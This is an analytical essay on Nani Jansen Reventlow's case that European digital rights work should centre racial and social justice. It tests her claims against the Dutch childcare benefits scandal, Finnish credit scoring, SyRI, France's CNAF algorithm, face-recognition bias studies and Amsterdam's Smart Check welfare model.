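# Nani Jansen Reventlow's argument that digital rights work must center racial and social justice

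## Nani Jansen Reventlow and the European digital rights field

Nani Jansen Reventlow (born 1978) is a Dutch human rights lawyer who founded the Digital Freedom Fund and Systemic Justice. The Digital Freedom Fund pays for court cases about human rights and technology in Europe. Systemic Justice helps communities that fight for racial, social and economic justice to use the courts. Since about 2020, Jansen Reventlow has argued that people who work on digital rights should put racial and social justice at the centre of their work, because algorithms and artificial intelligence do the most damage to people society already treats badly.

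In 2017 the Fund defined digital rights broadly, as human rights as they apply wherever people and institutions use digital technology. The right to privacy is a digital right when a phone company stores records of its customers' calls, and so is the right to social security when a welfare office uses software to select claimants for fraud checks. The European digital rights field consists of the organisations, lawyers and funders that defend these rights. Much of the dispute over Jansen Reventlow's argument is about how far the field has treated cases like the welfare example as part of its normal work.

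### From press freedom to the Digital Freedom Fund

Jansen Reventlow grew up in Amsterdam, the daughter of a white Dutch mother and a Black Malian father. In *Radicale rechtvaardigheid* (2024), an essay collection later published in English as *Radical Justice*, she recalls four years at a law firm where racism and sexism were part of the culture. She then joined a human rights non-profit and found that the non-profit world was not much better, though it hid these problems more effectively.

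The non-profit was the Media Legal Defence Initiative, which gives legal help to journalists. According to Wikipedia's *Nani Jansen Reventlow*, she oversaw its litigation from 2011 to 2016 and led or advised on cases involving more than 50 national jurisdictions. Her website lists work before the European Court of Human Rights, the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights and the regional courts of West and East Africa. The book also mentions one of these cases. According to the endnotes, which the Dutch broadcaster VPRO published online, the African Court ruled in December 2014, in its first case on freedom of expression, that imprisonment for defamation violated that right.

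In the same endnotes, Jansen Reventlow sets out the settled test that judges use in such cases. They first ask whether the state restricted someone's expression. If it did, they ask whether the restriction had a proper basis in law, served a recognised aim such as national security or public health, and was proportionate. The test works well when a government jails a journalist for a particular article. It is harder to see how a lawyer would begin to apply it to software that slightly lowers thousands of people's chances of getting a loan, when most of them will never learn that a computer scored them.

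During a fellowship in 2016 and 2017 at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, Jansen Reventlow developed Catalysts for Collaboration, a website of case studies meant to persuade digital rights activists to work together and to make strategic litigation part of their campaigns. Strategic litigation means bringing a court case to change law, policy or practice beyond the parties to it, such as suing a company to get a ruling that binds the whole industry rather than to get compensation.

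Jansen Reventlow (2018), in *Advancing digital rights in Europe*, traced the Digital Freedom Fund to a meeting that Open Society Foundations, a large philanthropic funder, had convened two years earlier, where digital rights experts asked for more litigation. Open Society, the Adessium Foundation and Omidyar Network provided the first money. The Fund started work in October 2017 and, as the Digital Freedom Fund (2018) announced, launched publicly on 25 January 2018 with bases in Berlin and Brussels. In its introductory post, the Fund described two main activities, paying for strategic cases and bringing together people who work on digital rights, and added that it would help litigators find lawyers willing to work for free. It does not bring cases itself or lobby.

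In an early interview with the online magazine Legal Dialogue, Jansen Reventlow explained how the Fund would choose cases. She wanted to know who the applicant's partners were, who would campaign alongside the case, and who would make sure a favourable ruling took effect. She thought a defeat could also be useful if the publicity pushed a legislature to act. By the end of 2023, the Digital Freedom Fund had approved its hundredth grant and paid out more than €4 million to nearly 70 organisations and individuals in around 30 countries, according to its *Annual Report 2023*.

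By then Jansen Reventlow had moved on to Systemic Justice. She says on her website that its purpose is to broaden access to the courts and strengthen communities' ability to use them.

### Why privacy and free expression came first

When Legal Dialogue asked Jansen Reventlow for examples of good work in the field, she named Max Schrems, the Austrian campaigner who took Facebook to court, and Digital Rights Ireland. She also mentioned the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte in Germany, La Quadrature du Net in France, Panoptykon in Poland and Liberty in the United Kingdom. In the summer and autumn of 2017 she had been asking people across the field what they were working on. The recurring themes were government surveillance, data protection, and the privacy of consumers whose household devices connect to the internet.

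Data protection law governs how organisations may collect and use personal data. In the European Union its main instrument is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Data protection overlaps with, but is distinct from, privacy, which is a human right against intrusion into a person's life, home and correspondence. Data protection law gives people specific rights against anyone who handles information about them, and lets regulators enforce those rights.

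Timing partly explains the field's priorities. A new law was about to apply across the European Union, and Jansen Reventlow told Legal Dialogue that differences in how countries implemented it would create "really interesting litigation opportunities". Foreign companies that wanted European customers would also have to comply, so a victory in Europe could change practice elsewhere. The threats that occupied the field also tended to come from legislation. In a profile on the non-profit jobs site Idealist, the Fund listed data retention (laws that make phone and internet companies keep records of their customers' communications), surveillance and content regulation, and said they affected privacy and freedom of expression. Germany had just adopted a law on online hate speech, which Jansen Reventlow called a serious infringement of free speech.

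The backgrounds of the people involved also mattered. The Fund's director and its legal adviser had both come from the Media Legal Defence Initiative, so free expression was the law they knew best. Jansen Reventlow has since put much more weight on who took part. In *Radicale rechtvaardigheid* she describes the GDPR debates as full of white, heterosexual, non-disabled men, among the activists as much as among the officials they were supposed to keep in check. New laws on other subjects should be enough to shift the field's priorities if legal opportunity set them, but if the field's make-up did, those laws would mostly give the same people new material to work with.

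### How the position widened

From the start, the Digital Freedom Fund defined digital rights broadly but gave narrow examples. In a December 2017 post, it defined them as "human rights as applicable in the digital sphere". The Fund reasoned that the line between online and offline life had blurred until it no longer mattered, since even a fridge was now a computer that also kept food cold. The definition therefore covered physical things such as devices and cables as well as online identities and communities. The Fund kept a separate term because a label can draw attention to the setting in which a right is under threat, as Hillary Clinton did in 1995 by insisting that women's rights are human rights. But the post listed the rights at stake as freedom of expression, freedom of assembly and privacy, "and the like".

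Jansen Reventlow's later argument had precedents in these years. She told Legal Dialogue that equality was among the rights the Fund covered. On artificial intelligence and automated decisions, she observed that the people who design technology are not a diverse group and that this affects what the technology does, and she asked what happens when certain groups are excluded or marginalised in digital life. A brochure from the Digital Freedom Fund (2019) listed AI's effect on equality and discrimination among its main questions, alongside free expression and the use of personal data. In 2018, though, Jansen Reventlow raised these matters in reply to a question about upcoming issues, after most of the conversation had dealt with surveillance and data protection.

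In February 2019, the Fund turned to a different set of rights when it hosted a one-day consultation for Philip Alston, then the United Nations' independent expert, or Special Rapporteur, on extreme poverty and human rights. Alston was preparing a report on the "digital welfare state", the use of digital technology to run benefits and other public services. Jonathan McCully (2019) wrote up the day for the Fund in *Digital rights are all human rights, not just civil and political*. The thirty digital rights organisations that attended described risk scores that flag claimants for suspected fraud, biometric identity cards that people must register for to receive benefits, and databases shared between government departments.

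Lawyers commonly divide human rights into two groups. Civil and political rights, such as free expression and privacy, mostly protect people from interference by the state. Socio-economic rights concern what people need to live decently. McCully wrote that conversations about digital rights tended to centre on civil and political rights, and that the consultation had shown how much technology also affects socio-economic rights, including education, housing, health and, above all in this case, social security. One participant saw a trade-off in which claimants give up some of their civil and political rights to exercise some of their socio-economic ones. For example, a person who must hand over a fingerprint to receive a benefit loses some privacy.

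Alston had already gathered evidence himself. McCully recounts that after visiting the United States in December 2017, Alston reported on systems that collect data about homeless people to match them with services, and on risk scores that courts use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. After visiting the United Kingdom, he criticised the automation of the benefits system and observed that governments often try out new technology on the poor first.

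It is not quite certain who wrote the post. The Fund's website names McCully as the author, but a Berkman Klein Center page with the same title attributes the central passage to Jansen Reventlow. It is safest to read the post as the Fund's position while Jansen Reventlow directed it. The post is about poverty, and it refers to poor and vulnerable people but does not mention race.

The list of publications and press coverage on Jansen Reventlow's website shows that race became a prominent subject in 2020. Many of the older items concern jailed journalists in countries such as Ethiopia and Rwanda. The list also includes "Why tech needs to focus on the needs of marginalized groups" and "Government algorithms are out of control and ruin lives". "Data collection is not the solution for Europe's racism problem" is about equality data, which are statistics broken down by ethnicity, religion or similar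 traits that governments or researchers collect to reveal discrimination. In a keynote in October 2020, Jansen Reventlow argued directly to the digital rights field that its work must center racial and social justice. In the same period, the Fund and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, began what they called a decolonising process, an initiative to change who holds power in the field. Politico, which put Jansen Reventlow on its 2021 list of influential people in European technology, called race one of Europe's "blindspots".

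The vocabulary changed along with the subject. Marginalised groups are people who have less power and protection because of race, poverty, disability, gender, sexuality, migration status or similar grounds. In *Radicale rechtvaardigheid*, Jansen Reventlow explains that she prefers "marginalised" to "minority" because "minority" makes the disadvantage sound like a fixed trait of the people concerned rather than something society does to them. "Racialised" similarly describes people whom a society treats as belonging to a race, with the disadvantages that this brings. She concedes in an endnote that societies racialise everyone, including white people, but she reserves the word for those whom society casts as "the other".

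Structural discrimination is disadvantage that institutions and rules produce in their normal working, whether or not anyone intends it. In a segregated city, a lender that scores applicants by postcode may turn down more Black applicants than white ones, even if nobody at the company considered race. An intersectional approach considers how several grounds of disadvantage combine in one person's situation. A Black woman in a wheelchair, for example, may meet obstacles that neither Black men nor white wheelchair users would recognise.

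By 2022 Jansen Reventlow was calling for an internet connected with all human rights, "not just privacy and expression", and her list now included science, culture, education, health and social security. She made this argument in a lecture that the Internet Society's Dutch chapter republished in shortened form as *Nani Jansen Reventlow about the State of the Internet* (Jansen Reventlow, 2022). She credited thinkers on race and gender such as Audre Lorde, bell hooks and Kimberlé Crenshaw, and researchers who had applied such ideas to technology, among them Ruha Benjamin, Safiya Noble and Joy Buolamwini. She still made privacy demands, including real consent, people's control over their own data and an end to the trade in personal profiles for advertising. But she now treated the data practices she opposed as products of unequal power, and argued that the internet could not be fixed while the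 power structures behind it stayed as they were.

### *Radical Justice*

Jansen Reventlow's book *Radical Justice* came out in Dutch in October 2024 and in English in March 2026, from Pluto Press in London. It has nine chapters, on subjects that include climate, free speech, litigation and reparations, and the seventh is about digital rights. In the Dutch edition's endnotes for that chapter, she cites research on the risks of period-tracking and fertility apps, a traditional privacy subject, and then sources on discrimination in credit scoring, the Gangs Matrix (a London police database of suspected gang members) and the outcry over England's A-level exam results in 2020. She also cites the Dutch data protection authority's finding that the tax office had handled childcare benefits in an unlawful and discriminatory way. That last source is somewhat at odds with a critique of the privacy approach,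 since a privacy regulator found the discrimination.

The notes also cite two American books from 2018: Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*, on racism in search engines, and Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, on technology that governments use on the poor. They include Alston's statement on the United Kingdom, which links directly to the 2019 consultation. The final notes cover alternatives that communities have built or proposed, including a French app for filming police violence and the principles of the Design Justice Network, which wants the people affected by a design to lead the designing.

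Publicity for the English edition has focused more on law and activism than on technology. In notes to an April 2026 episode, the podcast Simplify described Jansen Reventlow's career as building a model of legal action in which the communities most affected by injustice "stay in the driver's seat".

### The argument in outline

Jansen Reventlow argues that algorithms and AI do the most harm to racialised and marginalised people, because the technology reproduces and often worsens the structural discrimination they already face. She considers privacy law and technical fixes insufficient, because a system can comply with data protection rules and work as its designers intended while still helping an institution treat people unjustly. She also argues that the people who live with these harms, rather than the specialists who have spoken for them, should decide what the digital rights field works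 on and how.

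## Whether a focus on privacy misses who is harmed

Jansen Reventlow argued against a privacy-only approach in *Decolonising Digital Rights*, her October 2020 keynote at a conference on anthropology and technology. She took her examples from the conference's themes, starting with health.

The British government had launched its Test and Trace programme against COVID-19 that May. After the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, threatened legal action, the government admitted that it had not properly carried out a data protection impact assessment, a study of a project's risks to personal data. It abandoned its first contact-tracing app, and the replacement, released in late September, addressed some privacy objections. A privacy campaigner could reasonably call that a success. Jansen Reventlow asked whom the improved app would still leave out. It needed a fairly new phone,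 the right operating system and an internet connection, and its designers assumed that every phone had a single owner. Someone who could not afford such a phone, or who shared one with relatives, would not get reliable warnings however carefully the app handled its users' data.

She also cited an estimate by Oxford University researchers that more than half of a country's population would have to use a tracing app for it to work, and asked what would happen to everyone else. Her point about exclusion would hold even if an app worked with far fewer users, because people without phones would still get no alerts. The app would give them some indirect protection, since a user who stays at home after an alert cannot infect them. That makes it harder to agree with her suggestion that a government should perhaps not use an app unless it protects everyone. It seems better to run the app and reach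 the people it misses in other ways.

In her second example, a lender uses software to score applicants. The software learns from past lending decisions, so it can repeat old patterns of exclusion. Jansen Reventlow drew on Cathy O'Neil, an American critic of harmful algorithms, who has observed that lenders and others treat creditworthiness as a sign of responsibility, though it largely reflects wealth, which is closely correlated with race. People with poor scores cannot get ordinary loans, and payday lenders then target them with advertisements. Some employers also check credit scores when they hire or promote. Jansen Reventlow calls this "more than a question of privacy: it is a question of livelihood". These harms can occur even if the lender keeps the applicant's data secure.

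### Policing, essential services and borders

The keynote's evidence on credit was mostly American. In *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Marginalised Groups* (May 2021), Jansen Reventlow discussed European public bodies and companies and grouped the harm into three areas.

Police forces use past records to predict where crime will happen or who will commit it. If officers have patrolled one neighbourhood more heavily, the records will contain more crime from that neighbourhood, and the software will direct officers back there. Dutch police scored children under 12 on how likely they were to become criminals. *Data racism*, an essay by Sarah Chander of the European Network Against Racism, asserts that systems of this kind overwhelmingly list Black and brown men and boys, but gives no figures.

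Jansen Reventlow's fullest example from essential services is Universal Credit, which merged six British benefits into one monthly payment. The software sometimes wrongly treated people who received several pay cheques in a month as earning above the monthly threshold, which reduced their benefits. Claimants also had to apply online, which was hard for people without reliable internet access or digital skills, and then wait five weeks for their first payment. Jansen Reventlow counts both the harm caused by the software error and the harm caused by the online application and the wait, which were part of the design. The example concerns poverty and insecure work, and she offers no evidence about race in it.

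At borders, governments collect fingerprints, retinal scans and facial images, and use automated processes to help decide asylum claims. Jansen Reventlow cites reports of refugees who burned off their fingerprints for fear that officials would trace them and send them back. The example raises the question of whose privacy the field has defended, since one of its main concerns in 2017 was consumers with internet-connected household devices. It does not show that privacy is too narrow an idea, because the refugees' privacy is plainly at stake.

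### A man refused credit in Finland

The 2021 essay also describes a ruling by Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, which AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* covers more fully. In July 2015 a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties, who lived in a sparsely populated rural area, tried to buy building materials online on credit. Neither the lender, Svea Ekonomi, nor the credit register it consulted had any record of him missing a payment. Svea Ekonomi relied on a score from an outside company and did not look at his income. The company calculated the score from how common bad credit records were among people of his sex, age, language and place of residence. The scoring system gave men fewer points than women because men default more often, and it also gave Finnish speakers fewer points than Swedish speakers. Svea Ekonomi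 turned him down and, when he asked why, first replied that it did not have to give a reason.

Jansen Reventlow writes that the applicant would have got the loan if he had been a Swedish-speaking woman living in a city. According to AlgorithmWatch, either being a woman or speaking Swedish would have been enough, which makes the discrimination starker than she describes. In spring 2018 the tribunal found multiple discrimination, prohibited the practice and backed its order with a conditional fine of €100,000.

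The ruling is good evidence that a credit score can harm someone in a way that has little to do with secrecy or consent, but it does little to show that the harm falls mainly on racialised people. The applicant lost points for being a man and for being a native speaker of the majority language. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, Kirsi Pimiä, concluded in a statement published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, that "anybody can be discriminated against". Scoring people by mother tongue could well treat a Somali or Arabic speaker even worse, but the tribunal had no such applicant before it.

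After a separate complaint, Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman used data protection law to order the same lender, Svea Ekonomi, to change how it assessed customers, according to EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019). The ombudsman rejected the company's fixed upper age limit, because age alone does not show whether a person can pay, and objected that the automated process ignored applicants' finances. The tribunal had found much the same fault. The ombudsman also treated the credit check as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions made by software alone that seriously affect a person. Svea Ekonomi therefore had to explain the logic of the check to the person who complained, the kind of explanation it had at first refused to give the man in the tribunal case.

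### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is much better evidence about origin. The Dutch state pays part of working parents' childcare costs, up to about 90% for those on low incomes, and parents must repay anything the tax authorities decide they should not have received. For years the tax authorities demanded enormous repayments over small mistakes and wrongly accused parents of fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in early 2021.

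In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, described in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* how the benefits office chose whom to check. The office trained a model on correct and incorrect applications, producing a scorecard that assigned points to dozens of indicators. Every month the model added up the points for each application. Staff checked the 100 highest-scoring applications by hand, without being able to see why the model had picked them. A parent whose application was selected could face a delayed payment and a demand for documents.

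One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Foreign nationality raised the score, although the office's director said it was never enough on its own for a high score. The authority confirmed from documents that the office used the indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax administration itself said its use began in 2013. The office removed it when retraining showed it no longer helped predict errors.

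The authority found three violations of data protection law. The office had kept records of Dutch applicants' second nationalities without needing them, used nationality in the risk model, and used nationality when looking for organised fraud. The authority judged the last two discriminatory as well as unnecessary.

In *Government algorithms are out of control and ruin lives* (openDemocracy, 2021), Jansen Reventlow wrote that the authority had shown that officials singled out parents for their ethnic origin or dual nationality. That is not quite what it found, because the risk model counted a Dutch citizen with a second passport simply as Dutch. O'Sullivan (2026) makes a similar mistake in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, which says that the system's design penalised dual nationality. The authority did find that the office had stored second nationalities unlawfully, and it could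 not rule out that staff had included them in searches for unusual activity among particular groups.

Outcomes are a better test of Jansen Reventlow's claim than the list of indicators. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) measured them in *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022). It analysed data on everyone who received the benefit in two years, about 528,000 people in 2014 and about 664,000 in 2018. It counted people as of foreign origin if they had a foreign nationality, a second nationality or a recent date of migration. The table gives the share of each group that the office selected in 2014 and the ratio between the two shares.

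| Type of check, 2014 | Dutch origin | Foreign origin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "DT" supervision, the most common type | 10.37% | 16.56% | 1.6 |
| Risk model | 0.33% | 2.69% | 8.2 |
| "High benefit, high risk" rule | 0.48% | 2.63% | 5.5 |
| Organised-fraud investigations | 0.07% | 1.05% | 15 |
| Any of these | 11.03% | 21.38% | 1.9 |

By 2018 the overall gap had narrowed to 18.33% against 23.02%, but the risk model still selected people of foreign origin more than five times as often.

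The figures for dual nationals support the idea of structural discrimination. In 2014 the model selected 1.43% of them, more than four times the rate for people of Dutch origin, although the tax administration said second nationality had never been an indicator. Other items on the scorecard were presumably correlated with second nationality. The largest gap, however, was in organised-fraud investigations, which people ran, so an account of the scandal that concentrates on the algorithm leaves out the most unequal part. Investigators began with tips from the police, health services or other tax departments and then collected data on the families involved.

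Origin is harder to separate from poverty. The Institute found similar gaps when it compared parents by sex, number of children and type of childcare, but it did not request data on income. Low earners qualified for the highest rate of benefit, so a rule targeting large benefits was likely to catch many of them, whatever their origin.

Official statistics on the victims point to both factors. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Deelpublicatie CBS kenmerken gedupeerde gezinnen kinderopvangtoeslagenaffaire* (2022), a letter from the Dutch justice inspectorate to the government, presents data on 10,265 affected families. About 71% of the applicants were migrants or had at least one parent born abroad, with the largest group coming from Suriname. About 47% had incomes in the lowest fifth of the population, half were single parents, and two thirds had more debts than assets. The statisticians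 counted only people who had come forward and passed a first check, and they did not compare these families with other benefit recipients, so the data do not measure how much being a migrant raised a family's risk.

The total number of victims is also uncertain. Jansen Reventlow's op-ed gave an estimate of 46,000 wrongly accused parents. By April 2022 the compensation agency had recognised just over 24,000 applicants after a first check. By the end of 2025 it had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications it had received, which is the most parents it could have recognised.

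Much of the damage came after selection. The office could label a parent's debt as the result of intent or gross negligence. The parent then lost the right to an income-based repayment plan and had to repay everything within 24 months. From at least 2012 to 2019, the office applied the label automatically to debts above a set amount. Between 25,000 and 35,000 people received it, and judging from a later sample, it was wrong in about 94% of cases. An automatic threshold like this can ruin a poor family even if it uses no data about nationality.

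In a 2021 Politico article quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *Automated racism*, Jansen Reventlow criticised the Netherlands for failing to reckon formally with institutional racism. In 2022, the state secretary for finance acknowledged forms of institutional racism in the tax administration's use of a fraud register that listed nearly 250,000 people.

### The reply from privacy law

The Dutch data protection authority's findings also give privacy lawyers their best reply. The GDPR requires organisations to process personal data fairly as well as lawfully, and the authority reasoned that discriminatory processing cannot be fair. The government did not contest this reasoning, and Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021) reminded parliament that the government had endorsed the authority's conclusions.

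Privacy law helped to prove the discrimination, but the regulator acted too slowly to stop it. It received a first tip in April 2017. That July, the tax administration wrongly told the regulator that it held no data on second nationalities and did not use nationality to select these parents for extra checks. The office's director did not correct those statements until April 2019. The regulator's report came out 15 months later, long after the office had dropped the indicator for its own reasons.

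Lawyers had more success against SyRI, a Dutch system that combined data from several public bodies to flag people who might commit benefits fraud. Chander writes in her essay for ENAR that the government used it mainly in low-income areas where many "non-Western migrants" lived. The Public Interest Litigation Project led the challenge for a coalition that included privacy organisations and a trade union federation. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague struck down the SyRI legislation under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but held that this law did not strike a fair balance with privacy, largely because outsiders could not check how the system worked. They warned that SyRI might discriminate on the basis of poverty or migrant background, but did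 not rule that it had.

A privacy claim protected poor and racialised neighbourhoods without anyone having to prove discrimination, which would have been difficult because the model was secret. But the court did not decide whether the state may concentrate its suspicion on poor areas, and a government can respond to criticism of its safeguards by writing a new law with better ones. Jansen Reventlow notes in the 2021 essay that the Dutch government went on to propose a more invasive system, nicknamed "Super SyRI", that would also share data with private companies.

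Claimants in France are trying to combine arguments about privacy and discrimination. The CNAF, which runs family benefits, gives each recipient a suspicion score and uses the scores to select people for checks. Its algorithm analyses the personal data of more than 32 million people every month, according to Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026). In October 2024, 15 organisations brought a case before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, based on data protection law and the ban on discrimination. A later brief, filed by La Quadrature du Net and the other claimants, also argues that targeting single-parent families is direct sex discrimination.

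Ten more organisations joined in January 2026. That month the CNAF published the source code of its current model, which it had earlier refused to disclose. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) welcomed the disclosure but called it insufficient, because the coalition had obtained an internal CNAF study from 2025 that recognised discriminatory effects. La Quadrature du Net (2026) told the court that the study covers both the new model and the one used until January 2026. The coalition wants the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose answer would matter for welfare agencies across Europe. The claimants expected a hearing in spring 2026, but no judgment appears to have followed.

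The CNAF defends its checks as a way to pay people correctly. It says benefits depend mostly on what recipients declare, and that these declarations can contain honest or deliberate errors. It reports detecting more than €508 million in fraud in 2025, but that total does not show how much the scoring contributed. *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (CNAF, 2026) presents an ethics committee and a charter as safeguards for the new model.

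### A legal tool or an agenda

These cases are strong evidence that privacy law can help the people Jansen Reventlow has in mind, and she does not really argue otherwise. In the keynote she said that breaches of privacy are often at the root of other human rights violations, and she called for existing law to be enforced. Chander, who shares much of her outlook, wants anti-racist groups to build ties with privacy campaigners and learn from their lawyers.

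Privacy law does have limits. Data protection does little for someone whom a tracing app never records because they have no phone. It also does little about a harsh repayment rule that officials apply to accurate data. In such cases lawyers need equality law, social rights or a change in the benefit rules.

Most of the dispute, though, is about which systems the field's organisations investigate, and for whom. The French case suggests that this agenda has widened. La Quadrature du Net, which Jansen Reventlow once gave Legal Dialogue as an example of good work in the field, is leading a case about welfare recipients, and EDRi's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) lists EDRi among the new participants. It is unclear whether her criticism caused this change, since the Dutch scandal had by then given every digital rights organisation in Europe a reason to look at benefits offices.

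## Whether better data and fairer systems would solve the problem

The Dutch benefits office eventually removed nationality from its risk model, and Finland's regulators told a lender to look at applicants' finances. Many computer scientists and officials would like to make such repairs in advance by collecting more representative data, testing each system on different groups of people and correcting the gaps they find. Jansen Reventlow thinks this often fails to address the main problem, and she objected more strongly in 2021 than in 2020.

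### Four causes, and a stronger claim

In the October 2020 keynote, Jansen Reventlow gave four reasons why technology discriminates. First, people wrongly assume it is neutral, although designers build in their own idea of an average user. Second, those designers are mostly white, male and non-disabled. She cited an analysis of 177 Silicon Valley companies by the news site Reveal, which found that ten large firms employed no Black women in 2018. Third, engineers train software on records shaped by past prejudice, as with credit scoring. Fourth, engineers rarely work with social scientists. In her view, hiring more diverse engineers would not be enough, because the specifications they work to already reflect society's biases.

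The staffing figures do not show that mixed teams build fairer software, though some indirect evidence suggests that it matters where companies develop their products. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, cites a 2011 study which found that Western face recognition programs did better on white faces and East Asian programs on East Asian faces. The Federation thinks the training data probably explains the difference, so the study supports her third cause more directly than her second.

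All four causes concern how people make technology, which suggests that people could make it better. According to the keynote, systems would repeat past preferences unless someone made a conscious effort to change them. In May 2021, however, Jansen Reventlow wrote that the harmful uses of AI in policing, public services and border control "cannot be improved through better data quality". She wanted governments to restrict these uses, arguing that they deepen exclusion in themselves and that a system "working just as intended" can produce the same violations. A month earlier, in *There's No Such Thing as Flawless Facial Recognition Technology*, Jansen Reventlow (2021) had given "a definite no" to the question of whether anyone should want face recognition even if it worked nearly perfectly.

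Accuracy measures how well a system performs its task, but the task may be unjust. The Chinese government has widely used face recognition to watch Uyghurs, who would be worse off if the software made fewer mistakes.

But the claim does not fit all of her examples. Universal Credit's software cut some people's benefits because it miscounted their pay cheques, and a correct calculation would have prevented that harm. The Finnish credit case fits even less well, because the remedy there was better data about each applicant. Her argument is much stronger for systems meant to watch, exclude or deport people than for systems that distribute something people want.

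### Restricting technology or rebuilding it

The keynote's first remedy was a moratorium on new technologies until people understand their social effects. Jansen Reventlow proposed the guiding principle that nobody should develop or use a technology "unless we know and understand in full" its effects on human rights. Hardly any technology could pass that test, since some effects appear only in use. A workable version would need to specify how much evidence is enough and who has to produce it.

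She also called for red lines, meaning uses of AI that the law should ban. She wanted the people whose rights are most at risk to help draw them. For other uses, she wanted companies and governments to work with affected groups and with teams that include social scientists and campaigners, and regulators to enforce existing human rights law. She was wary of the "fuzzy" debate about ethics that companies preferred.

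In *Why tech needs to focus on the needs of marginalized groups* (July 2021), Jansen Reventlow put more emphasis on how technology is built. She rejected the idea that a privileged few should design technology, impose it on everyone else and then "fix" it. She argued that people should build it around the needs of communities and with their participation. Her examples included an app for recording police violence, made by a French collective led by people who had lost relatives to police brutality, a similar app from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and a project in Togo that takes a decolonial approach to smart cities.

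These proposals are in tension, because if some uses of AI are harmful in themselves, inviting the people affected to help design them will not make them acceptable. The examples suggest a possible solution. The police-violence apps let ordinary people monitor a powerful institution, so one could restrict the tools that institutions use on people and encourage the tools that people use for themselves. Jansen Reventlow does not state such a rule, and it would leave out many cases. For example, a benefits office needs some way to choose which applications to check, and the texts do not explain how to tell whether its software should be banned or redesigned.

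Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Substantive Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness*, criticise their field, algorithmic fairness, for comparing error rates between narrowly defined groups while neglecting the structures that produce inequality. They offer ten guidelines for how engineers can improve systems, but they accept that "principled non-deployment" is sometimes the right outcome.

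### What tests of face recognition have shown

The best-known evidence for measuring bias is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and sorted them by sex and skin tone. They ran the photographs through commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces as male or female. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

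In her July 2021 essay, Jansen Reventlow wrongly describes Buolamwini and Gebru's research as showing that facial recognition worked accurately only for white male faces. They tested gender classification, which is a different task from recognising who someone is. The errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women, and one program, Face++, did best on darker-skinned men. The correct findings would have supported her argument better, since they illustrate the intersectional point that race and gender combine.

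The essay also quotes IBM's claim that the fault lay in how companies trained the systems, not in the technology itself. Jansen Reventlow finds this position suspiciously convenient for big companies. IBM had a point about this defect, and publishing the error rates led to a real improvement. After the study, Microsoft balanced its training data and quickly made its program much more accurate on Black women, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

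Face recognition itself has also become far more accurate, but large gaps between demographic groups remain. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests commercial systems on its own collection of photographs. In March 2026, the best system at comparing two police mugshots missed about one true match in 500 when its cutoff was set to wrongly match two strangers only once in a million comparisons. The demographic gap is mainly in wrong matches, which can lead to false arrests. Among the ten leading systems in NIST's March 2025 results, wrong matches were on average about 23 times more common for people from West Africa than for people from Eastern Europe, and 4.6 times more common for women than for men.

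Those ratios are somewhat uncertain because NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for race, and photographs from different countries may differ in lighting or camera quality. The chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation that in practice the gap between racial groups is closer to 1.5 times. Some companies reduced their systems' relative bias within two or three years, while at others it grew. Balanced data does not always produce balanced results, so more representative photographs will probably shrink the gap without closing it.

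The Federation's cases of actual harm support Jansen Reventlow's emphasis on context. It counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after mistaken matches, mostly of Black people. Police often made matters worse by using blurred images or steering witnesses. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid installed face recognition mainly in non-white neighbourhoods, so even software with equal error rates across racial groups would have produced most of its false accusations there. The Federation recommends better testing and strict rules for users, and says policymakers must decide where face recognition is not legitimate at all. It also lists benefits that a general ban would sacrifice, such as New Delhi police using the technology to identify almost 3,000 missing children.

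### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to make a welfare algorithm fair. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to replace the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications to send to investigators. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw later obtained the model and data on its results. Their findings appear in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and, in more technical detail, in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

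The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims. It left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for ethnicity such as postcodes. It also hired the consultancy Deloitte, consulted data protection officials and carried out a human rights assessment.

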